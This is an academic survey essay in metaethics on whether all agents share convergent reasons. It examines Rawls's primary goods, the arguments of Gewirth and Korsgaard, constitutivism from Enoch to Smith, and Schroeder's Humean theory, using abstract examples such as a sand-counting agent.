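In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls puts people in much the same position as the parents in Kant's example, except that they are providing for themselves. He imagines parties who must agree, from behind a "veil of ignorance", on principles for the basic institutions of their society. They don't know their class, their talents or their conception of the good, which is Rawls's term for a person's view of what makes life worthwhile. They want to do as well as they can by that conception, so they need a way to choose without knowing what it is.

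Rawls answers that there are primary goods, things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants. He lists rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and self-respect as social primary goods, and thinks self-respect may be the most important. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are also primary goods, but he calls them natural because institutions influence them without directly distributing them. People with more of the social goods can generally expect more success in carrying out their plans, so the parties prefer more of these goods to less.

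In Rawls's theory, primary goods give the parties something to aim at and are used to measure how well off people are under different institutions. The parties choose a principle of equal basic liberties, followed by a second principle that requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Rawls argues in part that people choosing under such ignorance should be cautious and compare the worst positions they might end up in. Suppose one economy gives its richest group 100 units of income and its poorest 10, while another gives them 60 and 30. A cautious party who might belong to either group would choose the second. To make this comparison, she must assume that 30 units would serve her unknown ends better than 10.

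Rawls defends this claim of convergence only for human beings. He appeals to general facts about human wants and abilities and about social life, and he says that the goods *normally* have a use, whatever a person's plan of life. He does not need to show that a nonhuman agent, such as a machine interested only in grains of sand, would want self-respect.

### Lives that the goods serve badly

Kant had raised doubts about some of the things on the list. He says that nobody knows for certain what will make him happy. Wealth might bring a man worry and envy, and knowledge might only show him evils that he cannot avoid. A long life might be a long misery, and poor health has often kept people from excesses that good health would have allowed. So even someone who wants only to be happy can't be sure that any of these things will help, although Kant agrees that he can learn from experience what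 usually does.

In separate articles in 1973, Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz raised a different objection, this time to using primary goods as a neutral basis for choosing principles of justice. A good can be useful to everyone but much more useful to some people than to others. Suppose extra income would raise an art collector's success in living as she thinks best from 0.2 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would raise a hermit's only from 0.80 to 0.81. Both have a reason to want the money, but judging institutions by how much income they provide suits the collector far better.

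Rawls addressed the case of the hermit in 1971. He argued that it is rational for the parties to ask for a larger share in case they need it, because nobody has to accept more than he wants. Anyone who turns out to be an ascetic can give the surplus away.

This answer is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about how other people live. A woman might think that the only good life is one in a close community where everyone works together and nobody owns much. She can give away her own income but not her neighbours'. If they have private wealth and many opportunities elsewhere, they may leave, and the community may collapse. More primary goods for everybody could therefore make her life worse by her own standards. Nagel observed that primary goods are less useful for pursuing views on which a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. Schwartz's example was a socialist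 who believes in self-realisation through work and regards more than a modest amount of wealth as harmful.

The objection shows that in wanting primary goods, a person who knew nothing about her ends would be betting that she was not a communitarian. That bet might be reasonable, so the objection does not show that the parties would be irrational to want these goods. But Rawls's parties are supposed to be cautious. If they guard against being poor, it is not obvious why they should ignore the possibility that wealth and mobility would frustrate their view of the good life.

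### What citizens need

Rawls later changed his account of what makes something a primary good, most fully in his Dewey Lectures of 1980, in "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982) and in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He acknowledged that *A Theory of Justice* had left unclear whether the list of primary goods depended only on facts about human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person, and he concluded that it depended on both.

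On this view, primary goods are what citizens need as free and equal people who cooperate in a society over a complete life. Rawls holds that citizens have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Freedom of conscience is on the list because citizens need it to develop and exercise these powers, and income and wealth are there because they are all-purpose means to a wide range of ends.

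This means Rawls no longer has to claim that the hermit and the communitarian want a large income, or that primary goods serve all ways of life equally well. He can say that institutions should judge people's shares by their needs as citizens, and that people are responsible for adjusting their plans to the fair share they can expect. A communitarian might reasonably object that she doesn't accept this ideal of citizenship, but that is a dispute about justice, not about which means serve her ends.

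The revision also changes who has the reason. Rawls's earlier claim was about what any rational person would want, whatever his plan of life, but the later one covers only people who have a sense of justice and an interest in exercising it. An agent who planned very well but had no capacity to act on fair terms would not be a citizen in Rawls's sense, so the argument would not apply to his needs. Sharadin cites the later Rawls and describes primary goods as what a "rational and reasonable" person would want. For Rawls, being reasonable includes being willing to propose fair terms and to keep to them when others do. A ruthless agent may be rational without being reasonable. He may still want money and power for his own purposes, but Rawls's account of what citizens need gives him no reason to care whether anyone else gets a fair share.

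## Reasons drawn from having goals at all: Gewirth and Korsgaard

Rawls's later account of primary goods leaves out anyone who has no interest in fair terms. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard wanted an argument that would apply to such a person too. They asked what an agent has to accept to pursue any goal, and tried to show that this includes the claims of other people.

A survey of possible goals can always miss one, as Rawls's critics showed with the communitarian. An argument from what acting requires avoids this problem because it applies to anything that pursues a goal. But there may be very little that everyone must accept in order to act.

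### From acting to claiming rights

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He puts it in the first person, since he wants to show what each agent must accept from her own point of view. The outlines in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and in Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) come to roughly these steps:

1. I act for some purpose.
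2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have rights to them, and other people ought at least not to take them away.
6. I have these rights simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same rights.

The purpose need not be morally good. A burglar who breaks a window thinks getting inside is worth the trouble, and that is enough for the second step. Freedom is control over what one does. Well-being covers whatever a person needs to act at all or to act with a general chance of success, from life and physical integrity to education and self-esteem. Gewirth concludes that everyone should respect these rights in herself and in the people her actions affect. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency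 because, according to Bauhn, it combines the general features of agency with a demand for consistency.

The first four steps are instrumental. A burglar and a nurse want different things, but neither can do much to get them while locked up, so each has a convergent reason to want freedom. How much well-being they need is less clear. Someone who wants only to finish her soup doesn't need an education. The longer list makes more sense if she also considers purposes she may have later, as the parents in Kant's example do for their children.

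At the fifth step the argument stops being instrumental. In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says the agent first judges that freedom and well-being are good, then makes a "deontic judgment" in which she claims rights to them. He says in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that these rights are at first only prudential and become moral when the agent has to admit that other agents have them too.

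Gewirth argues by contradiction that an agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being, as Pomona College sets out his argument. Suppose she denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. Then she accepts that they may take them away, and so that she may be left without them. But she has already accepted that she must have them.

This is a contradiction only if "must" and "may" refer to the same standard. The two claims can both be true if "must" means that she can't achieve her purposes without freedom, and "may" means that others would violate no requirement that applies to them by taking it away. For example, if two shipwrecked sailors have one lifejacket, each needs it to go on acting at all, but each can admit that the other has no reason to hand it over.

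Bernard Williams made this objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He agreed that agents need freedom and will oppose interference, but denied that an agent must therefore think others ought not to interfere. A person deciding what to do is not making laws for everybody. She can lock her door to keep people out without thinking they have any reason of their own to stay outside.

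Gewirth's defenders can reply that the agent makes her claim from her own standpoint, where she cannot be neutral about losing what she needs for everything else. This would be a good answer to someone who said she didn't mind the loss. But the sailors mind very much, and each may fight for the lifejacket, yet they don't believe that one man's need gives the other a reason.

The seventh step, where the agent extends her rights to everyone, is sound if the earlier steps are. Let R(*x*, *y*) mean "*x* has a reason to protect *y*'s agency". The instrumental steps establish R(*x*, *x*) for each agent, which gives three claims in a group of three, but Gewirth needs all nine. If the fifth and sixth steps were sound, each agent would have to hold that everyone has a reason to protect her agency because she is an agent. To be consistent, she would then have to accept all nine claims. But an agent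 who values its own agency and nobody else's can accept only the first three claims without contradicting itself.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she grants that consistency can make me admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, but it doesn't make yours matter to me. Even if such an argument worked, she says, it would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you well, but we wanted to show that I owe it to you.

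Her own argument starts with reflection. In outline, it goes like this:

1. When I have a desire, I can step back and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. I cannot act until I treat something as a reason.
3. To decide what counts as a reason, I rely on a "practical identity", a description under which I value myself, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion.
4. I might give up a particular identity, but with none at all I would have no reasons and could not act.
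5. I need a practical identity because I am human, a reflective animal that cannot act without reasons.
6. So if I treat anything as a reason, I must value my own humanity for its own sake.
7. Reasons are public, so people can share them.
8. So I must value the humanity of other people too.

"Humanity" means roughly the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. Korsgaard presents the argument as a new version of one she finds in Kant. When we choose something, we regard it as good, but it would not be good if nobody cared about it. We treat things as important because they are important to us, so we must think that we are important. She restates the idea in *Valuing Our Humanity*, where she argues that we express the value we place on ourselves when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing.

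Sharadin describes Korsgaard as claiming that we have an instrumental reason to value our own capacity for having goals. An agent who loses the capacity to pursue goals is less likely to achieve most of them, so almost any goal does give her a reason to protect that capacity. But this is only a reason to protect it as a means to her goals. Korsgaard's sixth step requires us to value it for its own sake, and means-end reasoning doesn't show that we should.

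The sixth step is open to doubt even apart from instrumental reasons. My thirst makes a glass of water worth having, but I don't have to value being thirsty. Similarly, it isn't clear why I should value my humanity because it makes other things worth having. Korsgaard would reply that I can explain why relieving thirst matters by pointing to something else, such as my comfort or health, whereas such explanations end with my humanity. She would add that if it did not matter whether creatures like me lived up to their identities, nothing I cared about would give me a reason. This reply works only if whatever gives other things their value must itself be valuable, and a person who simply cares about her garden may not see why she has to believe that.

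### Whether reasons can be private

Even if the sixth step is sound, it establishes only that we must value our own humanity, as *Valuing humanity* points out. The agent who cares about no one else's agency could accept everything so far. To answer this agent, Korsgaard turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that referred to essentially private sensations. If whatever seemed to me the right use of a word *was* right, I could never misuse it, and the word would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons, like meanings, involve one party laying down a requirement that another could fail to meet, and so cannot be private either.

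She supports this with ordinary cases. If I call your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. When a student asks to see her busy teacher and they agree on three o'clock tomorrow, Korsgaard thinks it is natural to say that they have reasoned together and made one decision. If someone is tormenting me and I ask how he would like it, he realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. By understanding me at all, she argues, he acknowledges that each of us is someone, and he can't then treat only his own objections as reasons.

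However, Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that one could not in principle communicate to anybody, and not a personal language. The parallel conclusion is that I could not have reasons that nobody else could understand. A man selling his house may understand that the buyer's small savings are a reason for her to want a lower price, and still not count them as a reason to lower it. The student and the teacher could also agree on their appointment by each consulting a private diary and private wishes. Korsgaard asks why we should prefer that description when we readily accept that people can think together. Perhaps we shouldn't for most teachers and students, but the private description is true of the agent in the test case, and his ability to follow a conversation doesn't show that he is mistaken.

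### An agent that wants to stop being one

Suppose an agent's only goal is to stop being an agent. Gewirth's first four steps apply to it for a while, since it may need freedom and well-being to carry out its plan. But it needs them only until it succeeds, and it might not need them even before then. If it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding by itself, while a stranger could end its agency with certainty, the stranger's interference would promote its goal, and it has no instrumental reason to object. Gewirth could reply that the agent may waive its rights but must still claim control over whether to waive them. That would be true if it wanted to stop being an agent by its own choice, but it only wants to stop being one, whoever brings that about.

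Korsgaard could say that this agent is at odds with itself, because it relies on its capacity to set ends as the source of its reasons and then treats the capacity as worthless. But a committee can use its authority to vote itself out of existence without implying that it ought to continue. If valuing one's humanity means taking one's choices seriously, the agent may do that to the end. If it means wanting the capacity to last, the argument needs another premise. (Wanting to keep one's capacity for having goals is also different from wanting to keep the particular goals one has.)

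### Why be an agent?

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that an agent makes herself into a unified agent by acting, and that doing so commits her to morality. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that we can derive reasons from the nature of action or agency. Constitutivists often compare agents with things that have a built-in standard. A house is a shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad one, and nobody has to prove separately that houses ought to be dry. If agency has a standard of this kind, anyone who acts is subject to it.

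David Enoch objected in 2006 that this leaves open the most important question, which is whether anyone has a reason to be an agent. The rules of chess settle how a bishop moves, but they don't give anyone a reason to play chess instead of a slightly different game. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim that is supposed to be essential to agency. If a philosopher tells her that she isn't really acting unless she aims to constitute herself, she can reply that she is happy doing whatever she does instead. Any reason she has to be an agent must come from something other than what agency is.

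The usual reply is that nobody can quit agency the way they can quit a chess club. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is part of being an agent. Enoch doesn't think this helps, since someone who can't stop playing a game may still have no reason to play it well. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends constitutivism differently, arguing that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority and have greatly overestimated the objection.

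The reply from inescapability is stronger the less we include in agency. It is hard to deliberate without treating some considerations as reasons, so we would struggle to make sense of a shmagent who claimed not to do that, but it is much easier to deliberate without trying to become unified or respecting anyone's humanity. Gewirth's first four steps hardly depend on this dispute. The burglar wants to get through the window, which gives him a reason to want his hands free whether or not he has a reason to be an agent.

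### Street on what follows from valuing

Like Korsgaard, Sharon Street is a constructivist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains, constructivists deny that normative truths depend on normative facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Street's version for practical reasons, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to do something if their judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons.

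Which judgements survive depends on which ones the agent starts with. Walden quotes Street's denial that any "substantive moral conclusions" follow from the standpoint of normative judgement as such. On Street's view, a perfectly consistent torturer could have reason to torture if all his other judgements supported it, and the agent who values only its own agency need not be making any mistake.

Kantians have replied that Street concedes more than she realises. She accepts that a person who judges that she has reason to pursue an end is committed to taking the necessary means, and some of them argue that this formal commitment already leads to reasons that don't depend on what anyone values. It does lead to some such reasons, because together with a few facts about what action requires, it leads to Gewirth's fourth step. But that step concerns what an agent needs for herself and is not a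 moral conclusion, so Street can accept it. To refute her, a Kantian would have to derive reasons concerning other people from that step without assuming that the agent already cares about them.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, tries to do this from a Humean account of what agents are. He treats "agent" as a kind with a built-in standard, like "toaster". A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good agent knows her world and realises her desires in it. An ideal agent does both to the highest degree, and any actual agent has reason to want what her ideal counterpart would want.

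If Hume were right, the ideal counterpart could want anything. Smith argues that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a novelist wants to believe that her book is good. As an ideal realiser of desires she will believe it whether or not it is true, but as an ideal knower she will believe it only if it is true. Smith therefore gives the ideal agent a desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge, strong enough to override her desire to believe that the book is good.

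Smith thinks an ideal agent must also care about her future capacities, both for knowing things and for getting what she wants. He then argues by symmetry that it would be arbitrary for her to care about her own later capacities and not other people's. She directly controls her present beliefs and desires by exercising her rational capacities, but she has no such control over her later ones, so in this respect her later self is like another person. Smith concludes that every ideal agent wants above all to help and not interfere, which gives every agent a reason to do so. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then can't be bothered to go interferes with her in two ways, by giving her a false belief and by spoiling her chance of an evening she would have enjoyed.

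By Smith's standard, the agent in each test case is less than ideal, whether she wants to lose her capacities or doesn't care about anyone else's. Her ideal counterpart would have desires that override hers. But Smith's account then corrects the agent's goals, whereas a convergent reason serves the goals she has. If Smith is right, all agents share these reasons because all ideal agents share certain final desires.

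Resolving the contradiction doesn't require so many new desires. In the novelist's case, a desire not to interfere with her own present knowledge would be enough. Smith also considers a Humean who accepts the tension and judges agents separately on knowledge and on getting what they want. He calls this the most plausible Humean response, but rejects it because he thinks an account of the ideal agent with less tension is better. The symmetry argument is weaker. A woman translating Homer has an obvious reason to protect her future eyesight, because her later self will probably continue the translation and a stranger probably won't.

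Enoch's question also applies to Smith, whose examples of kinds with built-in standards include burglars. A burglar who keeps getting caught is a bad burglar, but that gives him no reason to practise if he would do better to find another job. In *Constitutivism*, a critical examination of Smith's view, Enoch allows that Smith's version, if right, is better placed than earlier ones to answer such objections. Smith (2025) answers in *The Ethics of Agency* that reasons for action get whatever authority they have from the standards internal to agency, so a sceptic has no further source of authority to ask about.

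The same essay gives a new argument for reasons that concern other people. An ideal agent's capacities must be robust, meaning that she must not have them by luck. If others merely happen not to want to deceive or obstruct her, she is vulnerable to their changing their minds. Smith infers that ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with them.

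But her protection comes from other people not interfering, whether they refrain because they wish her well or because they can't interfere. An agent strong enough to defeat every attempt to deceive or obstruct it would also have robust capacities, even if it didn't care about anybody else's. Smith adds that agents may depend on others to develop their capacities in the first place, as every child does. This gives a powerful adult a reason to be glad that her parents were kind, but it doesn't require her to be kind to anyone now.

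## Reasons that any desire would support: Schroeder's Humean account

Unlike Smith, who arrives at reasons that everyone shares by correcting what people want, Mark Schroeder leaves their desires as they are, however odd. He suggests in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) that almost any desire might support the same moral reasons.

Schroeder starts with the example of a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. The difference obviously has something to do with what they like. According to the Humean theory of reasons, desires explain every other reason in the same way as they explain Ronnie's.

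Now suppose Katie needs help. In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder treats this as a reason for anyone to help her, but admits it seems implausible that everyone has a desire that would explain that reason. Philosophers who accept the Humean theory have often concluded that morality is less objective than it looks. Gilbert Harman held that moral claims bind only people who have implicitly agreed to them, Foot once held that they give reasons only to people who care about morality, and J. L. Mackie held that they are all false. Schroeder wants to avoid these conclusions. He calls his version of the theory hypotheticalism, and *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010) describes it as a proof that a Humean theory can be defensible.

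### One reason resting on many desires

Schroeder first separates a reason from the conditions that make it a reason. On his view, Ronnie's reason is just that there will be dancing, and his liking for dancing is a background condition. That condition isn't part of the reason, just as the conditions a thing must meet to be a carrot aren't part of the carrot. Some philosophers think instead that Ronnie's full reason is that there will be dancing *and* that he likes dancing. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, points out that if they are right and the Humean theory is true, no two people ever strictly share a reason, because each person's reason includes a fact about that person.

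On Schroeder's account, different desires can support the same reason. The lounge has coffee, and this is a reason for Susan to visit it because she wants some. She also wants to discuss an idea, and philosophers tend to gather where coffee is served, so this second desire supports the same reason. She would lose the reason only if she lost both desires.

Schroeder then supposes that some reasons have support from almost every desire anyone could have. Let D be the set of an agent's desires and S(*r*) the set of all possible desires that would support reason *r*. The agent has *r* if and only if

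D ∩ S(*r*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one of her desires supports it. If two or more do, she can lose any one desire and keep the reason. For Susan's reason to visit the lounge, S(*r*) is small. If it contained every possible desire, anyone who wanted anything would have *r*, and Schroeder doubts that something with no desires would be an agent at all.

Schroeder wants the reason to help Katie to depend on no desire in particular. He contrasts this with David Velleman's hypothesis that all possible agents have certain aims in common. A shared reason could depend on a common aim, but an agent without that aim would not have the reason.

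### How little promotion it takes

The argument works only if helping Katie promotes almost any desire. It would fail if an act promoted a desire only when the act was necessary for satisfying it. Schroeder rejects this strict view using the example of a driver who wants to be home by six and can take one of three routes. Timely will get her home by six but goes through an ugly part of town. Compromise is pretty and gives her an even chance of being on time. Scenic is just as pretty but will certainly make her late.

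Neither Timely nor Compromise is necessary, yet her wish to be home by six seems to give her some reason to take each. If she also cares about scenery, Compromise may be her best choice. The scenery can't make it better than Scenic, so the chance of getting home by six must do so. The same is true if that chance is only 1 per cent, though the advantage is then much smaller.

Schroeder concludes that promotion can be very weak, and in the book he requires only that an act make success more likely than doing nothing would. He thinks it not incredible that acting morally does as much for nearly any desire as Compromise does when the odds are minute, though he admits that this would need a lot of defence. In the book's worked example, a mistaken belief about any subject might lead to other mistakes and eventually make it harder for Mary to buy new shoes. Similarly, we can imagine that someone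 who stops to mend Katie's bicycle hears from her that a shoe shop is having a sale.

### Eating a car for its iron

If promotion is this easy, people have reasons to do ridiculous things. Schroeder says you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron.

Schroeder accepts that there is such a reason and explains why the claim sounds absurd. We usually mention reasons because they deserve attention, so a listener assumes that the reason is a fairly good one. She assumes this even more strongly if the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, because nearly every act has some poor reason in its favour and saying so would be uninformative. If this is right, the claim about the car should sound less mad once Schroeder mentions the iron, and less mad again once he adds that the reason is about as poor as reasons get, and both additions do help a little.

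This explanation works only for weak reasons. Schroeder's Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and his Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a picture from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. If they want these things most, it is harder to say that Lucille has only a weak reason to stake out victims, or that Margaret has only a weak reason to build a spacecraft in her backyard. To say so, Schroeder has to deny that wanting something more gives a person more reason to pursue it.

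McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, suspects that the theory gives everyone a reason to do everything. He quotes Schroeder as saying that you have a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting you home on time. Scratching your ear has some chance of doing that, and so does driving off a cliff, if only through an extremely unlikely quantum event. The definition of promotion, which compares an act with doing nothing, excludes the cliff, since a driver who stays where she is presumably has a better chance. But it may not exclude harming Katie, since someone who pushed her off her bicycle might also hear about the sale as a result. Schroeder also requires that a reason help to explain why the act promotes the desire, but McPherson conjectures that any explanation loose enough to connect Katie's need with everybody's desires will also make her need a reason to harm her.

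### Evers on whether everyone has a reason to help

Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, argues that the theory gives people too few reasons. ("Agent-neutral" is Schroeder's term for reasons that everyone has.) His argument about Katie comes to this:

1. Her need gives someone a reason to help only if helping would actually make something he wants more likely than doing nothing would.
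2. Whatever "doing nothing" means, it involves doing something other than helping her.
3. Most desires, such as wanting an ice cream or wanting to see one's parents, have so little to do with Katie that helping her makes their satisfaction no more likely than doing something else would.
4. So most desires give nobody a reason to help her.

An agent could have only desires like these. It would then have no reason to help, so not every agent would have that reason.

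The third premise is the doubtful one. Evers supports it with an argument about Mary, who wants shoes and is considering an abstract truth of metaphysics. He supposes that believing this truth is as likely to affect her shopping as not believing it is to leave her shopping unaffected, and infers that the belief makes her no more likely to get the shoes. This doesn't follow, because those two chances could be equal even if every effect of the belief were helpful.

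Exact equality between the prospects of helping and not helping would be a coincidence. But Evers needs only the weaker point that a remote effect could as easily be bad as good. Suppose that for each of a person's desires, helping Katie is as likely to lower the probability of satisfying it slightly as to raise it, and that these effects are independent. The chance that helping her promotes at least one of *n* desires is then

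1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

That chance is one half for an agent with a single desire and over 99.9 per cent for an agent with ten. So nearly all agents with ten desires have a reason to help her, as Schroeder hoped. But the chance that helping her works against at least one of the ten is also over 99.9 per cent, so nearly all of them also have a reason against helping her.

Schroeder's account could do better if helping people mostly promoted the helper's desires rather than frustrating them, as it often does among neighbours. But whether this is true in general depends on how people treat those who help them, and Schroeder can't make it so by weakening the requirements for promoting a desire.

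Evers also asks what would make one baseline the correct one. If nothing does, a person may have a reason to stop torturing a cat relative to one baseline and none relative to another. Contrastivists such as Sharadin and Dellsén can accept that, but it won't satisfy someone who wants it to be simply true that everyone has the reason.

### How much the shared reason weighs

Even if everyone has a reason to help Katie, it may be too weak to matter. On the view that Schroeder calls proportionalism, a reason's weight varies with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the act promotes that desire. In the simplest version,

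weight = *s* × Δ,

where *s* is the strength of the desire and Δ is the increase in the probability of satisfying it. Say that Ronnie's desire to dance has a strength of 100, and that helping Katie makes him one in a million more likely to dance. His reason to help her has a weight of 0.0001. If he also has a desire of strength 1 to finish a crossword, and staying at home raises his chance of finishing it by 50 percentage points, his reason to stay at home has a weight of 0.5, which is five thousand times as great. Adding more desires hardly helps. Two hundred desires as strong as his desire to dance, all equally promoted by helping Katie, would bring the total to only 0.02.

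Schroeder agrees that this would be a serious failure, since the reason not to murder has to be a good one for everybody, and equally good. He therefore rejects proportionalism. Ronnie has his reason because he likes to dance, but it doesn't follow that the reason's weight depends on how much he likes dancing.

On Schroeder's view, a weighty reason is one on which a person ought to place a lot of weight in deciding what to do. He illustrates this with an example about evidence. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. This is a good reason to believe that he stole the book, but a worse one if Tom has an identical twin, Tim, and worse still if there is a third identical brother. The brothers' existence is a reason to place less weight on what you saw, though it isn't evidence that Tom is innocent. If their mother says that Tim is in Bangkok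 all week, you have a reason to worry less that you saw Tim. Eventually these further considerations run out, and then we can work out how weighty the original evidence is.

The book turns this idea into a definition with two parts, which Evers quotes. One set of reasons is weightier than another if the second set is empty and the first isn't. It is also weightier if the reasons to place more weight on the first set are weightier than the reasons to place more weight on the second. Only reasons of the right kind count, which for a chess move are the reasons a person has because she is playing chess. All agents place weight on reasons when they decide what to do, so Schroeder infers that the right kind of reasons for placing weight are those that all agents share. If Ryan can't stand Katie, his dislike is peculiar to him, so it doesn't reduce the weight of his reason to help her.

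Evers replies with the example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Someone who likes both, but also likes variety, should place more weight on his liking for vanilla if he had chocolate yesterday. This is an excellent reason, but not all agents share it. The example suggests that Schroeder has excluded too much. Even if he is right to exclude Ryan's dislike, he still has to show that the reasons everyone shares favour placing weight on Katie's need.

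The definition also fits badly with weak promotion. The comparison of weights has to end, and it can end only when one of the sets is empty. But if McPherson is right that nearly everyone has some reason to do nearly everything, everyone has some reason to place more weight on either side, so neither set will ever be empty. Schroeder needs weak promotion for the Katie case, but it could leave him unable to say how weighty any reason is. If he makes promotion stricter, he may lose the shared reasons his account of weight relies on.

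Later critics have raised other objections to the account. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) argues that it faces a vacuity problem, which technical repairs might solve, though not easily. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that a Humean should accept proportionalism after all. If so, the shared reason to help Katie is probably too weak to serve as a moral reason.

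### What explains the reason

Someone could grant that everyone has a weighty reason to help Katie and still think Schroeder gives the wrong explanation of it. Surely Ronnie should help her because she needs help, not because helping her might somehow lead to dancing.

Schroeder can reply that her need *is* the reason. Ronnie's desires are only in the background, and he doesn't have to think about them when he decides to help. This is a good answer to the objection that the theory makes all moral reasons selfish.

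It doesn't fully answer Evers, who distinguishes two ways in which a reason might be independent of desires. In the weaker sense, losing any one desire wouldn't remove the reason. In the stronger sense, whether a person has the reason doesn't depend on the content of any of his desires. Schroeder offers only the weaker kind, and Evers thinks that moral reasons may well require the stronger. He quotes Richard Joyce's remark that when we condemn a criminal, we don't first find out what he wants, and we don't change our minds on learning that his crimes served his desires well.

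In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder argues that Katie's case is a poor place to find out what reasons are. It would be a mistake to study Eve to learn what makes one person another's ancestor, because in the story she is everyone's ancestor and there is nobody to compare with her descendants. Katie's need is similarly a reason for everyone, whereas we can compare Ronnie with Bradley, who lacks Ronnie's reason. Schroeder allows that there may be two kinds of reason, but he expects them to share something that makes them both reasons.

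That is a fair motive for looking for desires behind the reason to help Katie, but it doesn't show that there are any. Suppose helping her would slightly reduce Ronnie's chances of getting each thing he wants. Her need would be just as great, but on Schroeder's definition it would no longer give him any reason to help her. Moving his desires into the background doesn't change this.

### An agent with one narrow desire

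An imaginary agent wants only to finish counting the sand on a certain beach before Friday's storm. Katie is stuck in a ditch five miles inland. Two desires supported Susan's reason to go to the lounge, but this agent has only one desire, so whether it has a reason to help Katie depends on whether that desire supports helping her.

Suppose the agent has an 80 per cent chance of finishing if it keeps counting, and a 75 per cent chance if it spends an hour helping Katie. Helping her lowers its chance of finishing compared with counting, and makes no difference compared with standing idle for an hour. So the agent has no reason to help her on either reading of "doing nothing". On Elson's lower baseline it does have a reason, because it could do something even worse for the count, such as smashing its instruments. But that baseline also gives it a reason to spend the hour admiring the view.

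Schroeder's fallback is to narrow who counts as everyone. McPherson reports two versions, one covering all possible human beings and the other only the people around here. Human beings want many things, and other people can help with most of them, so the claim is more plausible for us than for the sand-counter. But the narrower claim resembles Kant's claim about beings who depend on one another. McPherson thinks that the claim about all humans is nearly as hard to defend as the original, and that a Humean willing to restrict it to the people around here might as well relativise reasons to each individual. *Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality* also finds that the theory falls short of the agent-neutrality that moral reasons need, and recommends a more modest aim.

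Schroeder is still right that all reasons could depend on desires while some depended on no desire in particular, so a promotionalist can accept that there are convergent reasons. But to show that there are any, she needs to find means that reliably help with very different goals. The sand-counter has a strong reason to keep its instruments working, and agents with other projects have similar reasons to maintain their own. It would also have a strong reason to help Katie out of the ditch if she owned the only boat to the beach and would lend it in return, though it might have a stronger reason to take the boat without helping her.

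## Reasons to seek and follow evidence

True beliefs seem to help with very different goals. The sand-counter can't count a beach without knowing where the beach is, and a machine that wanted to cover the same beach with concrete would need to know that too. Schroeder needed to show the same about helping Katie, but the sand-counter would gain little from most acts of kindness. According to Sharadin's (2016) *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, Robert Nozick compared truth with Rawls's primary goods because it helps with such different goals.

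Epistemic instrumentalists think we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so serves our goals. Intrinsicalists think it is a basic truth that evidence gives us reasons for belief, whatever our goals are.

Hilary Kornblith argues for instrumentalism with the example of someone choosing between two toasters. She has to work out what each purchase would lead to and how much she values the results. If she gets this wrong, she may buy the toaster that serves her worse, whatever she wanted from a toaster. Kornblith thinks the same is true of choices in general. The argument comes to this:

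1. Whatever an agent wants, there are some questions on which a true belief would make her more likely to get it.
2. Beliefs that the evidence supports are more likely to be true.
3. So whatever an agent wants, she has an instrumental reason to follow the evidence on those questions.

Promotionalism explains this reason easily, but means-end coherence doesn't. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of seminar notes, points out that means-end coherence applies to intentions, and beliefs are not intentions. It may require the shopper to intend to read some reviews, but it doesn't govern what she concludes from them.

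Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, adds an argument from coincidence. We have reason to believe what the evidence supports, and believing it is also useful. An instrumentalist can say that we have the reason because the belief is useful, whereas Cowie argues that everyone else has to treat the match as an embarrassing coincidence. The argument assumes that the reason and the usefulness go together, however, and the best-known objection to instrumentalism consists of cases where we seem to have reason to believe what the evidence supports even though believing it isn't useful.

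### Truths that serve no goal

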